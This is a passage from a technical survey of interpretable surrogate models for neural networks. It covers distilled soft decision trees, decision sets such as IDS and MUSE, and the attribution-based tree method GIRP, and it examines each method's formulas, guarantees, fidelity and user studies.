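The user picks the size of the tree. Unlike the greedy algorithms of the previous section, gradient descent then adjusts all the filters, biases and leaves together. In the exclusive-or square, no first split has any gain, but gradient descent can still improve the root once the branches below it differ slightly.

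The loss that Frosst and Hinton print contains a mistake. It takes the logarithm of a sum that is never positive, so it has no real value. Their text describes the loss as the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target distribution, weighted by the leaf's path probability, which is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^{\ell}_k.$$

Here P^ℓ(x) is the probability of reaching leaf ℓ, Q^ℓ_k is that leaf's probability for class k, and T_k is the target probability of that class (not a temperature). The printed formula has an extra logarithm around the whole sum, presumably a mistake.

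The corrected loss is calculated for each leaf separately and then averaged. With the leaves held fixed, it is lowest when each input goes entirely to the leaf that fits its target best. It therefore favours sending each input down a single path, which helps anyone reading the tree one path at a time.

Training can also get stuck. If a node sends almost every input the same way, its sigmoid is nearly flat, the gradient is close to zero and the node stops learning. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches. Let α_i be the average probability of going right at node i, with each input weighted by its probability of reaching the node. The node's penalty is

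$$-\lambda\, 2^{-d} \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\log \alpha_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\alpha_i)\right],$$

where d is the node's depth and λ sets the overall strength. Apart from the factor in front, the penalty is 0.69 for an even division and 2.31 if 99% of the inputs go one way. It halves with each level because an even division makes less sense further down. A node near the bottom may have to separate only two classes, one of them much more common than the other, and forcing it to divide its inputs equally could lower the accuracy. Few examples from each training batch reach the deep nodes, so Frosst and Hinton also estimated α_i there over a longer run of batches.

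### How far the trees agreed with their teachers

In 2017 Frosst and Hinton tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), on positions from the game Connect4 with the final result as the class, and on capital letters described by numerical attributes (Letter). On MNIST, the targets combined the true labels with the network's predictions. The trees had eight levels of tests, or nine for Letter. Accuracies are in percent:

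| | Soft tree, trained on labels | Soft tree, distilled | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.45 | 96.76 | 99.21 |
| Connect4 | 78.63 | 80.60 | not reported |
| Letter | 78.0 | 81.0 | 95.9 (ensemble) |

Distillation improved the tree on all three problems. It closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network on MNIST, but only about a sixth on Letter.

Frosst and Hinton report accuracy but not fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree and the network agree. The accuracies still put limits on the fidelity. On MNIST, the distilled tree is wrong on 3.24% of test images and the network on 0.79%. They disagree least if the tree repeats every one of the network's mistakes, with the same wrong digit each time, which leaves disagreements on 3.24 − 0.79 = 2.45% of the images. They disagree most if they are never wrong on the same image, which gives 3.24 + 0.79 = 4.03%. Fidelity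 on MNIST is therefore between 96.0% and 97.6%. On Letter, where the error rates are 19.0% and 4.1%, the same calculation gives disagreement between 14.9% and 23.1%, so fidelity is between 76.9% and 85.1%.

On MNIST, these limits show that distillation made the tree agree with the network more often. The tree trained on labels has an error rate of 5.55%, so it must disagree with the network on at least 4.76% of images, which is more than the distilled tree's maximum. On Letter, the two trees' ranges overlap (17.9% to 26.1% for the tree trained on labels), so the accuracies don't show whether distillation had the same effect.

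The limits also don't show whether the tree makes the same mistakes as the network. The network misclassified 79 of MNIST's 10,000 test images. The tree may have misclassified all 79 in the same way, or none of them. Someone who wants to know why the network misclassified a particular digit therefore can't assume that the tree misclassified it too.

### One leaf or all of them

A soft tree sends every input to every leaf with some probability, and Frosst and Hinton considered two ways to get an answer from it. The first uses the distribution of the most probable leaf. The explanation is then the list of filters on the path to that leaf, with the direction taken at each, so a tree with eight levels gives eight filters. The second averages the distributions of all the leaves, weighted by their path probabilities. In the exclusive-or example, the first method gives "yes" a probability of 1,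 while the second gives it 0.845.

"Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree" takes each prediction from the most probable leaf. Averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate in the paper's tests, but the prediction then depends on every filter in the tree. A tree with eight levels has 255 filters, only eight of which are on the path to any one leaf. Using a single leaf seems right for a model meant to be readable, since a small gain in accuracy is not worth an explanation about thirty times as long.

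*A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a third way, which is to take the likelier branch at each node. This can end at a leaf other than the most probable one. Suppose an input goes right at the root with probability 0.6, and the node on the right divides it evenly between two leaves. Each of those leaves then has a probability of 0.3. If the node on the left sends 90% of its share to one leaf, that leaf has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and is the most probable, although the likelier branch at the root leads away from it. When decisions are this close, the filters on the path to the most probable leaf don't fully explain why it is the most probable, because the other leaves' probabilities depend on filters elsewhere in the tree.

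The computation needed for averaging also matters on small devices, because the number of leaves doubles with each level. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026) describes a chip that avoids this computation by following randomly drawn paths. The result is correct on average, but two runs on the same patient can follow different paths and would then have different explanations.

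### Whether anyone can read a path of filters

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each filter has 784 weights, and a path of eight filters has 6,272. Drawing a filter as an image makes it easier to interpret, and Frosst and Hinton do this for a tree with four levels. The filter at one of the lowest nodes is very easy to interpret. Only 3 and 8 are still likely there, and the filter responds to the two areas where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. On Connect4, they interpret the root filter as separating games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

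These are favourable cases, though. The 3-or-8 node is easy to interpret because the tests above it have ruled out the other eight digits. The root has to divide all ten digits with a single weighted sum of pixels, and there is no reason to expect that sum to match anything people have a name for. The tree in the drawing also has only 15 filters, while the tree that scored 96.76% has 255. Bastani and colleagues tested whether their students could follow a path or predict the tree's output, but Frosst and Hinton did no such test with readers.

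Later authors mostly doubt that soft trees are readable. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, trained a soft tree with 445 parameters on a problem with only two features, and judged that it offered little or no interpretability. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) compares drawings of soft trees with those of trees that use hard, axis-aligned splits, and finds the hard trees much easier to read, both at single tests and as a whole. The same work promotes the method that produced the hard trees, but its reasons are sound: each soft test mixes many features, and no test sends an input down just one branch.

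Other researchers have changed the tests to suit images. In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), each test looks for a part of the image that resembles a stored patch that a reader can view. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) extends soft trees to work on images directly, and claims that its trees have far fewer nodes and are easier to read than earlier soft trees.

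### A tree to use in place of the network

Frosst and Hinton proposed using the tree to make predictions in place of the trained network, rather than to explain the network. They argued that it was wise to give up on understanding a network through its hidden units, because the effect of each unit depends on all the others in its layer. Their tree imitates the network's outputs but works "in a completely different way".

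If a hospital used the soft decision tree itself to classify patients, the filters on a patient's path to a leaf would be the actual grounds for the classification. If the hospital kept the network and used the tree only to explain it, the path would explain only the tree's decision. The network might have reached the same answer on other grounds, or a different answer.

The tree made about four times as many mistakes as the network on MNIST and almost five times as many on Letter, so Frosst and Hinton understate the gap when they write that the tree may perform slightly worse. But the tree is often much faster than the network, and it is two or three percentage points more accurate than the same kind of tree trained on labels.

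### Later soft trees

Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, measured how much the inner workings of a soft tree can differ from its teacher's. Their teachers were hand-written controllers instead of networks. The controller for landing a simulated spacecraft can be written as a tree of weighted sums, so they could compare its tests with those of soft trees trained to imitate it. Soft trees with four levels agreed with the controller on 85.4% of decisions. The average distance between their weights and the controller's was 0.84, compared with 0.92 for random trees. Two soft trees trained in the same way were 0.50 apart. Trees with different weights can divide the inputs in similar ways, so these distances may exaggerate the difference. But a reader of the tree would look at its weights, and these were only slightly closer to the controller's than random weights were.

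Ding and colleagues also tried to make the trees more readable by keeping only one feature per test and making the splits hard. On the cart-pole problem, agreement fell from about 94% to about 50%, no better than guessing between the two possible moves, and the average score fell from 500 to about 40. One known solution pushes right when three times the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is positive, which a test of one feature can't express.

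Making the splits hard lowers accuracy much less if the tests keep all their weights. Moayyedi and Yang converted a soft tree this way after training it on the labels of their two-feature problem. The tree had 63 tests, and its accuracy fell from 90.35% to 83.10% with hard splits. A network of similar size reached 97.80%. When they sharpened the splits gradually during training, accuracy was 91.85% before the conversion and 91.80% after it. Two conventional hard trees scored below 60% on the same data, but they were limited to 15 tests. Since a hard tree with 63 tests reached 91.80%, the low scores probably come from the size limit and the training methods, not from the hard splits.

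In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) avoid converting soft tests to hard ones by using hard, single-feature tests throughout training. They use the slope of a sigmoid only to calculate the updates. Their method learns a controller directly from the task, so there is no teacher network for the tree to explain.

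Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, distilled soft trees from a network that controls a heat pump. They identify two problems with the usual soft tree. The number of nodes grows exponentially with depth, even in branches where the network's behaviour is simple, and training is sometimes unstable because a change near the root alters what every node below it receives. Their partly greedy method trains one node at a time, keeps the nodes above it fixed, and always expands the leaf whose output is furthest from the network's. Given enough nodes, these trees came closer to the network's performance than full trees of the same size over a 14-day test. The test compared rewards, which combine comfort and electricity cost, so it does not show how often the tree and the network chose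 the same setting.

Soft trees may not be worth using on ordinary tabular data. Shamir (2025), in *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, reimplemented Frosst and Hinton's tree and trained it on the labels of seven clinical datasets. Each model was scored by the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Soft trees with three levels averaged 0.87, compared with 0.83 for ordinary trees of the same depth, 0.89 for random forests and 0.88 for logistic regression. Logistic regression passes a single weighted sum through a sigmoid, so it is equivalent to a soft tree with one test. The three-level soft tree has seven tests, which makes it harder to read, and it scored no higher on average.

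Fixed leaves may also be a poor choice. Li and colleagues compared several designs of soft tree, with small networks as the tests at the nodes, on a set of small colour photographs. Fixed leaves trained by gradient descent along with the rest of the tree, as in Frosst and Hinton's design, gave the worst results. Setting the leaves by a separate procedure worked better, but the resulting tree depended on the random starting point. One run grouped the classes in a way that partly matched natural categories such as animals, while another produced no meaningful groups and was less accurate. Someone who saw only the first tree could easily have concluded that the model had learned those categories.

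A tree can also learn from a network's probabilities without soft splits. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) distils networks into ordinary decision trees, and notes that a soft tree is built much like a neural network. In *Rectified Decision Trees*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) changed the rule for choosing splits so that it accepts probabilities as labels, while each input still follows a single path. To their surprise, the trees were also smaller than standard ones.

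## Decision sets: unordered if-then rules that describe a network

A reader of a rule list needs the earlier rules to interpret a later one. In a medical example from *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016), the third rule assigns diabetes to people aged 60 or over with a body mass index above a threshold, but only if neither earlier rule applies. The first rule assigns smokers over 50 with a respiratory illness to lung cancer, and the second covers anyone else at risk of depression. Diseases that first appear far down the list get the narrowest rules or are described only as whatever remains.

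The rules in a decision set have no order, so a doctor can check the rules for diabetes without reading those for lung cancer. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) traces the idea to 1991, when Clark and Boswell adapted an algorithm for rule lists to produce unordered rules.

### Learning a decision set from data

Interpretable Decision Sets (IDS) learns such a set from labelled data. Lakkaraju and her colleagues designed it as a classifier, not to explain a network, but training it on a network's outputs instead of the labels makes it a surrogate for that network.

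IDS first collects candidate rules. It uses the Apriori algorithm to find every combination of conditions that holds for at least a certain share of the cases (1% in the experiments). Apriori can skip any combination that includes a rare condition, because two conditions can't often occur together unless each is common by itself. IDS then pairs each combination with each class. For example, "smoker and over 60" gives one candidate rule for diabetes and another for asthma.

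IDS picks a subset of these candidates using a score, a weighted sum of seven terms. Here N is the number of cases, K is the number of combinations, and L is the length of the longest combination. The overlap of two rules is the number of cases that satisfy both.

| Term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| K − number of rules | a small set |
| L·K − total number of conditions | short rules |
| N·K² − overlap between rules for the same class | little repetition |
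| N·K² − overlap between rules for different classes | few contradictions |
| number of classes with at least one rule | a description of every class |
| N·K − cases that each rule gets wrong, added up | precision |
| number of cases that some rule gets right | coverage |

With 100 candidates there are about 10³⁰ subsets, too many for IDS to check. It relies instead on the score being submodular, which means it has diminishing returns. Suppose a rule correctly covers ten patients. Adding it to an empty set raises the last term by ten, but if other rules already cover six of those patients, adding it raises the term by only four. For submodular scores, a method called smooth local search adds rules that raise the score and removes rules that lower it, judging each by its average effect on random subsets. The expected score of the result is at least about 2/5 of the best possible.

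This guarantee means very little here because a set with no rules can satisfy it. With 100 combinations, 1,000 cases and equal weights, the empty set scores 20 million on the two overlap terms and 100,000 on precision. Adding rules can raise only the class and coverage terms, by little more than 1,000 together, so the empty set gets over 99.99% of the best possible score. Coverage would need about 30,000 times the weight of the other terms for the guarantee to rule out an empty set. The large constants don't change which set is best, so the search may still find good rules, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

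The printed algorithm also ends with a strange step, which draws a random set of rules. Each rule the search kept has a 2/3 chance of being included, and each rule it rejected has a 1/3 chance. A second run returns exactly the rejected rules, and IDS takes whichever result scores higher. With 300 candidates, the random set has at least 100 rules on average, while the medical decision set in the paper has 12. The released code also includes a deterministic search, which may have produced the short sets.

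On the medical data, which covers about 150,000 patients with six diseases, those 12 rules averaged 3.17 conditions each. IDS scored 61.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect ranking, compared with 63.3 for a single decision tree and 63.9 for a random forest. Removing the two terms that reward brevity raised its score to 63.6 but made the rules about twice as long.

Lakkaraju and colleagues also report that rival methods had rules about three times as long. For rule lists, they include the conditions from all earlier rules in each rule's length, which is fair because a reader needs them. Counted this way, a list of 32 rules must average at least 16.5 conditions per rule, even if each rule adds only one. The paper reports 8.6 for such a list, so its comparison of lengths is unreliable.

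### Whether people read sets better than lists

The user study is the best evidence for decision sets. In it, 47 Stanford students from a data mining course each saw either the medical decision set or a rule list learned from the same data. They described two diseases in their own words and answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether certain symptoms were enough to be sure of lung cancer.

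| | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per description | 113 s | 397 s |
| Words per description | 31 | 121 |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false answer | 28 s | 36 s |

The gap in correct descriptions is far too large to be due to chance. The times and word counts are less certain because they include only descriptions that both graders marked correct, probably seven or eight for the rule list. Readers of the list often forgot that a rule applies only when all the earlier rules fail. Bastani and colleagues found that their students had the same difficulty.

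However, the grading made the decision set easier to describe correctly. A correct description had to explain all the rules for the disease, which one can do for a decision set by restating them. The grading guidelines don't mention patients who satisfy rules for two diseases, or none. If a patient satisfies rules for two diseases, IDS predicts the class of the matching rule with the highest F1 score on the training data. If no rule matches, it predicts the most common class. According to the paper, one of these fallbacks decided between 14% and 22% of cases.

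### Two-level sets that explain a black box

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju and Caruana, 2017) adapts decision sets to explain existing models, using a method called BETA. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents nearly the same method under the name MUSE, with more datasets and full proofs. Both methods use a dataset and the black box's output for each case, whereas TREPAN generates new inputs to query.

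The explanation has two levels. An outer condition defines a region, such as "smokers who don't exercise", and the rules inside it describe what the model does there. Formally, the explanation is a set R of M triples (q, s, c), where q is the outer condition, s the inner condition and c the class. An input satisfies a rule if it meets both q and s.

The score combines three aims. For fidelity, it counts the cases that satisfy a rule but get a different class from the black box B:

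$$\text{disagreement}(R) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big|\{x \in D : x \text{ satisfies } q_i \wedge s_i,\; B(x) \neq c_i\}\big|.$$

The second aim is unambiguity, which means that each case should satisfy exactly one rule. Two measures track it:

$$\text{ruleoverlap}(R) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{j \neq i} \big|\{x \in D : x \text{ satisfies both rules } i \text{ and } j\}\big|,$$

$$\text{cover}(R) = \big|\{x \in D : x \text{ satisfies some rule}\}\big|.$$

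The third aim is interpretability. If width means the number of conditions joined by "and", the measures are

$$\text{size}(R) = M, \qquad \text{numpreds}(R) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big(\text{width}(q_i) + \text{width}(s_i)\big),$$

together with maxwidth, the largest width of any q or s, and numdsets, the number of different regions. A last measure, featureoverlap, compares every region with every inner condition and adds up the features they share. Keeping it low separates the features that define the regions from those that explain the model's behaviour inside them.

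The method maximises a weighted sum that rewards high coverage, few predicates, and low feature overlap, rule overlap and disagreement. It also sets hard limits, which in the experiments were 20 rules, 5 regions and a width of 7. The search starts from the best single rule, then deletes or exchanges rules as long as each change raises the score by at least a set factor. It repeats this process on the leftover candidates and keeps the best result.

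For k limits of a suitable kind, called matroids, the theory promises at least

$$\frac{1}{k + 2 + 1/k + \delta}$$

of the best score, where δ is a small positive number. With three limits this is a little under 1/5. The constants are even larger than in IDS, so an empty explanation would again nearly reach the maximum with equal weights.

The proof also has a gap, because the limit on the number of regions is not a matroid. In a matroid, if one permitted set of rules is smaller than another, it is always possible to add some rule from the larger set to the smaller one without breaking the limit. Suppose the limit is one region, the smaller set has one rule about smokers, and the larger set has two rules about non-smokers. Adding either non-smoker rule to the smaller set makes two regions, which breaks the limit.

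Users can choose features of interest in advance. A doctor who wants to know how a network's predictions vary with patients' exercise and smoking can enter those two features, and the method builds the outer conditions only from them. The inner rules can still use other features, although the score discourages repeating exercise and smoking there.

### A small example by hand

Suppose a network approves or refuses loans, and a two-level set describes it as follows, with income and debt in thousands:

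```
if homeowner:
    A: if income > 40, approve
    B: if debt > 20, refuse
if not homeowner:
    C: if debt <= 10, approve
    D: if debt > 10, refuse
```

Eight applicants make up the dataset:

| Applicant | Homeowner | Income | Debt | Network | Rules satisfied | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 60 | 5 | approve | A | approve |
| 2 | yes | 50 | 10 | approve | A | approve |
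| 3 | yes | 45 | 30 | refuse | A, B | refuse |
| 4 | yes | 25 | 30 | refuse | B | refuse |
| 5 | yes | 30 | 5 | approve | none | approve |
| 6 | no | 35 | 0 | approve | C | approve |
| 7 | no | 20 | 8 | refuse | C | approve |
| 8 | no | 30 | 20 | refuse | D | refuse |

Applicant 3 satisfies two rules with opposite answers. BETA and MUSE break such ties by using the rule that agrees with the black box more often. Rule A agrees with the network on two of the three applicants it covers, and rule B agrees on both of the applicants it covers, so the decision set uses rule B and answers "refuse".

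Applicant 5 satisfies no rule and so gets the default, which is the network's most common answer among the cases that no rule covers. Applicant 5 is the only such case, so the default is the network's answer for that applicant, "approve".

The explanation matches the network on seven of eight applicants, a fidelity of 87.5%. Its disagreement is 2 because the formula also counts applicant 3 as an error for rule A, even though the tie-break gives that applicant the network's label. The text of the 2019 paper instead describes disagreement as the number of cases on which the whole explanation and the black box differ. The ruleoverlap is also 2 because the formula counts the pair A and B in both orders. Cover is 7.

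### What ties and defaults do to the claim

The explanation outputs "refuse" for applicant 3, a homeowner who earns more than 40,000, although rule A, read alone, implies that the network approves every such applicant. To predict the explanation's output, a reader has to add "unless debt exceeds 20" to rule A. Rule A would work the same way in a rule list that put B first, and the default would be the final "else".

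The hidden order also depends on other applicants. If the network had approved applicant 4, rule B would match the network's decisions on only one of two applicants. Rule A would then win the tie, and the explanation would approve applicant 3, even though applicant 3 would be unchanged and the network would still refuse the loan. A reader can't see any of this in the printed rules, whereas a rule list at least shows its order.

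The default is no better. A homeowner with no income and no debt satisfies none of the four rules either, so the explanation approves the loan because the network approved applicant 5. Checking the rules would not reveal this reason.

Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) argue in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* that when IDS ranks rules by F1 score, it brings back the order that decision sets were supposed to remove, in a form that is harder to trace. Filip and Kliegr's (2019) reimplementation of IDS, *PyIDS*, sorts the rules by F1 score and classifies each case with the first rule that fits.

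Overlap should be rare, since the score penalises it. For the depression data described below, both papers on two-level sets report overlap of 1% to 2% and cover of 95% to 98%. If so, reading each rule alone is nearly right on average, though not necessarily for every rule. A rule that covers 3% of patients could lose two thirds of them to a higher-ranked rule when total overlap is 2%.

The figures for IDS itself are harder to believe. The paper reports an average overlap of 0.09 per pair of rules on the medical set. Twelve rules make 66 pairs, so the average patient would satisfy about six pairs, roughly as if every patient satisfied three or four rules. This overlap doesn't fit the claim that ties and defaults together decided at most 22% of cases. One of the two figures was probably calculated differently from how the paper describes.

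Later tests by others found much more overlap. In *Diverse Rule Sets* (Zhang and Gionis, 2020), IDS produced no overlap on a dataset of 150 flowers, but on a dataset of 1,473 survey records, 1,178 satisfied more than one rule. That is 80% of the data, which may well be the entire training portion. Zhang and Gionis were promoting a rival method and found IDS hard to tune, so this may not be its best performance, although anyone else using IDS would have to tune it too.

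One can still read each rule alone as a summary of what the network does in one region, but not as an instruction for working out the explanation's answer. Rule A, for example, accurately describes the network if it comes with its own agreement rate: the network approves two out of three homeowners who earn more than 40,000. No other rule can change that rate. The disagreement formula therefore makes sense, because it counts each rule's own mistakes even when a tie-break would hide them.

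Yang and van Leeuwen propose another remedy, for rules that give probabilities. In their example, one rule gives winter flights in snow a 72% chance of delay, and another gives evening flights from large hubs a 35% chance. For a flight that satisfies both, their method uses the share of delays among all flights that satisfy either rule, so neither rule takes precedence. They prove that overlapping rules with different probabilities fit the data worse, which pushes the learning algorithm towards rules that give similar probabilities where they overlap. Like IDS, their method learns from data, and they do not use it to explain a network.

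### How well two-level sets describe a network

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested MUSE on three datasets: about 86,000 defendants in bail cases, 21,000 high-school students and 33,000 people with or without a diagnosis of depression. They used it to explain neural networks, boosted trees, random forests, single trees and support vector machines. They give detailed results only for a five-layer network on the depression data and say that the other results were similar. BETA had been tested only on the depression data.

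In the 2019 paper, MUSE reaches a fidelity of about 80% with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods need at least twenty to match it. (The 2017 paper reports 85% for what looks like the same experiment.) With the same number of rules, plain IDS trained on the network's outputs does about as well as MUSE. The two-level form therefore seems to reduce the number of conditions needed, but not the number of rules.

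Lakkaraju and Caruana also compared BETA with LIME. BETA reached about 85% fidelity with five regions, while LIME needed about twenty local models.

Neither paper reports how often the network gives its more common answer, so a fidelity of 80% or 85% is hard to judge. If the network classifies 75% of people as healthy, a single rule that predicts "healthy" for everyone has 75% fidelity. Ten conditions is also a lot for one rule, compared with about three in the medical rules that the Stanford students read.

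The low overlap and high cover result partly from the tuning. Lakkaraju and colleagues adjusted the weights so that the explanation covered at least 95% of the validation cases, applied more than one rule to at most 5% of them, and matched the network on at least 85%.

In a user study, 33 people each saw one kind of explanation of the depression network and answered five questions about it. Another 11 answered the same questions with a two-level set whose regions used the features in the question. Both papers report the same numbers, so they describe one study.

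| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level set | 94.5% | 160 s |
| IDS | 89.2% | 231 s |
| Rule list | 83.7% | 369 s |
| Two-level set with chosen features | 98.3% | 78 s |

If the 33 people were divided evenly, each group gave 55 answers, and the two-level set beat IDS by about three answers. This is weak evidence, and the papers report no significance test. The time saving is more convincing, particularly with chosen features. It makes sense that people find an answer faster when the explanation puts the relevant features first, but they need to know their question beforehand.

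The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the explanation, whether or not it matched the network. At 85% fidelity, someone who understands the explanation perfectly is still wrong about the network for about one patient in seven, and a rule set built to mislead could score just as well on this test. All 12 people who were also asked to choose between MUSE and LIME for questions of this kind preferred MUSE, but LIME was badly suited to the questions because it doesn't specify where each of its local models applies.

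### Too many candidates and too few bins

Lakkaraju and colleagues wrote that IDS could learn from hundreds of thousands of cases in a few minutes, but *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) reports that the released code was too slow to be practical with more than 1,000 candidate rules. On the datasets small enough to try, IDS was less accurate than most of the other methods, even when its weights were chosen using the test results. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) repeats both findings.

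Filip and Kliegr rewrote the program to store the overlaps between rules in memory instead of recalculating them. Their version was up to several orders of magnitude faster than the original but still took about four seconds to choose from 35 candidate rules. They timed it on the 150 flowers because neither program could handle public datasets about as large as those in the 2016 paper. They also found that repeated runs of smooth local search could return quite different rule sets, so running the program again may give a reader a different explanation.

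Most of the computation goes into the overlap terms, which compare every pair of rules. A thousand candidates make about half a million pairs. The number of candidates grows quickly with the number of features. The diabetes data that the decision-set program could not handle in the tests by Bastani and colleagues has 384 yes-or-no features, which allow 73,536 pairs of "yes" conditions. Raising the minimum share of cases that a candidate must cover leaves fewer candidates, but it also removes rules about small groups. Even with a minimum of 1%, a pattern that affects fewer than 330 of the 33,000 people in the depression data can't appear in a rule.

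Apriori also needs features with a few fixed values, so users must first divide numbers such as age into bins. If one bin covers ages 30 to 50 and the network's answer changes at 37, no rule can capture that change. If ages are spread evenly, a rule for the whole bin is wrong about 35% of the people in it. Finer bins reduce this error but produce more candidates. Ten numerical features with three bins each give 435 combinations of one or two conditions, while five bins each give 1,175, which is more than the original program could handle.

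*QCBA* (2017) repairs some of the damage by adjusting the finished rules to the original numbers. Applied to IDS, it gave a statistically significant improvement and cut the average rule from 2.2 conditions to 1.6 or fewer. This adjustment took under a second, while IDS itself took a median of 34 seconds, even after the number of candidates had been reduced.

*Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) gets candidate rules from a random forest instead of Apriori. The forest is trained on the black box's outputs, and each path in its trees is a candidate rule. The method keeps the paths that are short enough, cover enough cases and match the black box often enough on the cases they cover. A greedy algorithm then repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most remaining cases. Each rule has to meet the fidelity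 requirement by itself, which suits the weaker claim that a rule can be read alone as a summary.

They found that a flat list of rules makes it hard to see, for instance, whether all the rules that share a condition lead to the same answer, so they arranged the finished rules in a hierarchy that readers can explore. This partly reverses the move from trees to sets. They tested the method on ten public datasets, with neural networks or support vector machines as the black boxes. When there were two classes, rules with one or two conditions were usually enough to cover nearly all cases. But the rules only had to match the black box on 85% of the cases they covered, and coverage fell sharply on every dataset as this requirement approached 90%.

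## Building a global account out of local explanations

Suppose a network predicts risk from age alone, and in a hospital's records nearly every patient over 65 is retired and nearly everyone younger is not. A tree fitted to the network's predictions for these patients may test for retirement instead of age and still agree with the network almost every time. The tree then has high fidelity but gives the wrong reason for the predictions. A local explanation can distinguish the two features. LIME, for example, alters them separately, which shows that the output changes only with age.

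Several researchers collect local explanations of many predictions and summarise them. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) calls this more promising than training a global model to imitate the network directly. Setzu adds in *GLocalX and the Local to Global explanation paradigm* that local explanations are easier to obtain and need only a fraction of the data. This matters to auditors, who may not have the training data.

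The first argument needs a qualification, because LIME and Shapley values also use only the network's outputs. Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, apart from sampling noise, however differently they work inside. In the hospital example, LIME adds queries about patients who hardly occur in the records, such as a retired 40-year-old. TREPAN also generates such patients, because it draws each feature independently, and a tree fitted to them would also show that only age matters.

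### A tree grown from attributions

GIRP (Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka, 2018, *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning*) grows a tree from attributions instead of outputs. It starts with a contribution matrix that has a row for each case and a column for each feature. The entry c_j^i is the contribution of feature i to the network's output for case j, according to a local method such as LIME.

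A candidate split tests the value of one feature i, for instance "income above 30,000", and divides the cases into a left group S_L and a right group S_R. Its score is the difference in that feature's average contribution between the two groups:

$$G = \frac{1}{|S_L|}\sum_{j \in S_L} c_j^i \;-\; \frac{1}{|S_R|}\sum_{j \in S_R} c_j^i.$$

If income adds 0.3 on average to the approval scores of people who earn more than 30,000 and subtracts 0.2 from those of everyone else, the split at 30,000 has an absolute score of 0.5. GIRP makes the split with the largest absolute score and repeats the process inside each group until it reaches a maximum depth or a minimum number of cases.

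The score ignores group sizes. Among 1,000 applicants, a test that separates 20 people with an average contribution of 0.6 from 980 who average zero scores 0.6. A test that divides the applicants in half, with averages of 0.25 and −0.25, scores only 0.5, so the method picks the first test. An ordinary regression tree grown on the same contributions takes group sizes into account and would rate the even split about nine times as high as the other. Ignoring group sizes is odd for a method meant to find rules that affect a substantial part of the data, and only the minimum group size limits the effect.

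GIRP then prunes the tree. For each internal node, it averages the absolute scores of all the splits from that node down. It removes the subtree with the lowest average and repeats this until only one node remains, producing a series of progressively smaller trees. To choose among them, GIRP recalculates every split's difference on held-out cases. A difference that has changed direction counts as negative, so a split that scored 0.5 at first and is now 0.1 in the opposite direction counts as −0.1. GIRP keeps the tree with the largest total.

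This check guards against chance patterns in the sample of cases. It can't detect mistakes in the attributions, because the same local method supplies them for both sets. It also doesn't penalize large trees, and the trees chosen for the scene network described below usually had five to ten levels.

### Rooms, newsgroups and intensive care

Yang and colleagues tried GIRP on a random forest and two neural networks, one of which was a deep residual network that recognises scenes in photographs. Single pixels are useless as features here, so another network divided each of 400 photographs into objects such as sofas and cabinets. They then added noise to one object after another, recorded how the scene network's scores changed, and estimated each object's contribution with a linear model, as LIME does.

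GIRP grew one tree for each type of room. The most discriminating objects were cabinets for kitchens, sofas for living rooms, beds for bedrooms and toilets for bathrooms. The reported accuracy was 100% for photographs with a cabinet, a stove and a dishwasher, and 95.8% for those with a sofa, a cushion and a fireplace. Each figure may rest on as few as 20 photographs, the minimum for a node. If the true accuracy were 86%, a perfect score on 20 photographs would occur about one time in twenty.

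Yang and colleagues say the trees increased their confidence in the network because it picks the right objects. This is weak evidence. Kitchens contain cabinets, so a tree grown from the photographs' true labels, without any network, would probably look similar.

The text example is more convincing, but the model was a random forest of 500 trees, not a neural network. It classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism with 92% accuracy. The most important words in GIRP's tree were "Posting", "Rutgers" and "com", which would be hard to guess from the topic alone, while "God" and "Christians" appeared only lower down. Ribeiro and colleagues had already noticed such irrelevant words in explanations of single posts and reported that they were much more frequent in one class than the other. GIRP showed that the problem affected the whole collection.

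The intensive-care example used RETAIN, a recurrent neural network that predicts whether a patient will die and, along with the prediction, calculates how much each past diagnosis contributed to it. The most relevant code was palliative care within the past month, with a mortality of 85.3%. A code for jaundice around birth pointed to survival. Yang and colleagues treat jaundice as protective, but the code may simply separate newborns from adults.

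RETAIN's contributions were known to change when the network was retrained on a resampled dataset. Yang and colleagues tested whether a global tree would make sense anyway, and found that it did. However, they didn't retrain the network and grow a second tree, which would have shown whether the tree was any more stable than the contributions.

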